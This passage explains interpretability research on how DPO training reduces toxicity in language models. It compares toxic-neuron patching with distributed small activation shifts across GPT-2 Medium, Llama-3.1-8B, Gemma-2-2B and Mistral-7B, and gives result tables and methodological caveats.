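where $m_i$ is the activation of neuron i and $v_i$ is the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream. Lee and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise toxic comments, which gave them a direction W for toxicity. They then picked out the neurons whose vectors point most nearly in that direction. Several of these vectors raise the probability of swear words and insults.

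After DPO, the toxic vectors were almost unchanged, but the toxic neurons were less active. Lee and colleagues concluded that many small parameter changes in earlier layers had shifted the residual stream so that it no longer triggered these neurons. They also lowered toxicity to 0.305 by subtracting one toxic vector from the last layer, which showed that these vectors can influence the output. But they chose how much to subtract based on general text quality, not on how much training had reduced the neuron's activation. Their experiments therefore did not establish how much of DPO's effect came from the reduced activation of these neurons.

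Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, measured that share in four models. In each original model, they set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to their average values after DPO. They also measured how much each neuron's contribution to toxicity fell during training:

$$\Delta_i=\big(m_i^{\text{before}}v_i^{\text{before}}-m_i^{\text{after}}v_i^{\text{after}}\big)\cdot\frac{W}{\lVert W\rVert}$$

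A positive value means that DPO made the neuron's contribution less toxic, which was true of 52 to 58 percent of all neurons. Yang and colleagues sorted these into four groups, according to whether the neuron's vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative before training. They then patched all four groups together. The shares in the table are fractions of DPO's total reduction:

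| Model | Toxicity before | After DPO | Toxic neurons patched | Share | All four groups patched | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% | 0.139 | 121% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% | 0.278 | 85% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% | 0.260 | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% | 0.138 | 117% |

The toxic neurons thus explain between 2.5 and 24 percent of the reduction, depending on the model. The share is highest in GPT-2 Medium, the model the early account was based on, but even there the account misses most of the reduction.

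The rest comes from very many small changes. For example, if a toxic neuron's vector has a component of 0.5 along W and its activation falls from 0.40 to 0.10, its contribution to toxicity drops by 0.15. If another neuron's vector has a component of −0.02 and its activation rises from −0.10 to −0.09, its contribution drops by only 0.0002. A thousand neurons like the second would together outweigh the toxic one, and in Llama-3.1-8B the activations of about 239,000 neurons changed in the direction that lowers toxicity.

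The shares in the last column can exceed 100 percent, probably because the four groups contain every neuron that moved in the helpful direction and none that moved the other way, while DPO itself includes both. The selection also used activations from after training, which favours a strong result, although a separate classifier scored the generated text.

The patch also removes each neuron's normal variation, because it fixes the neuron at one average value for all prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, a measure of word overlap with real Wikipedia text fell from 0.225 to 0.207 under the patch, compared with 0.221 after DPO. Patching an equal number of randomly chosen neurons would show whether any of the drop in toxicity comes from disturbing neurons in general.

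Another experiment avoids the selection problem because it uses no activations from the trained model. Yang and colleagues changed the activations of 55 percent of the neurons in each original model by 1 percent, in the direction that should reduce toxicity. Toxicity fell to 0.203 in GPT-2 Medium, 0.241 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.216 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.125 in Mistral-7B, which is as low as or lower than under DPO in every model. Word overlap fell more than under DPO, to 0.196 in Llama-3.1-8B. Small coordinated shifts can therefore reduce toxicity as much as training does, even though hardly any of them would rank among the largest activation changes.
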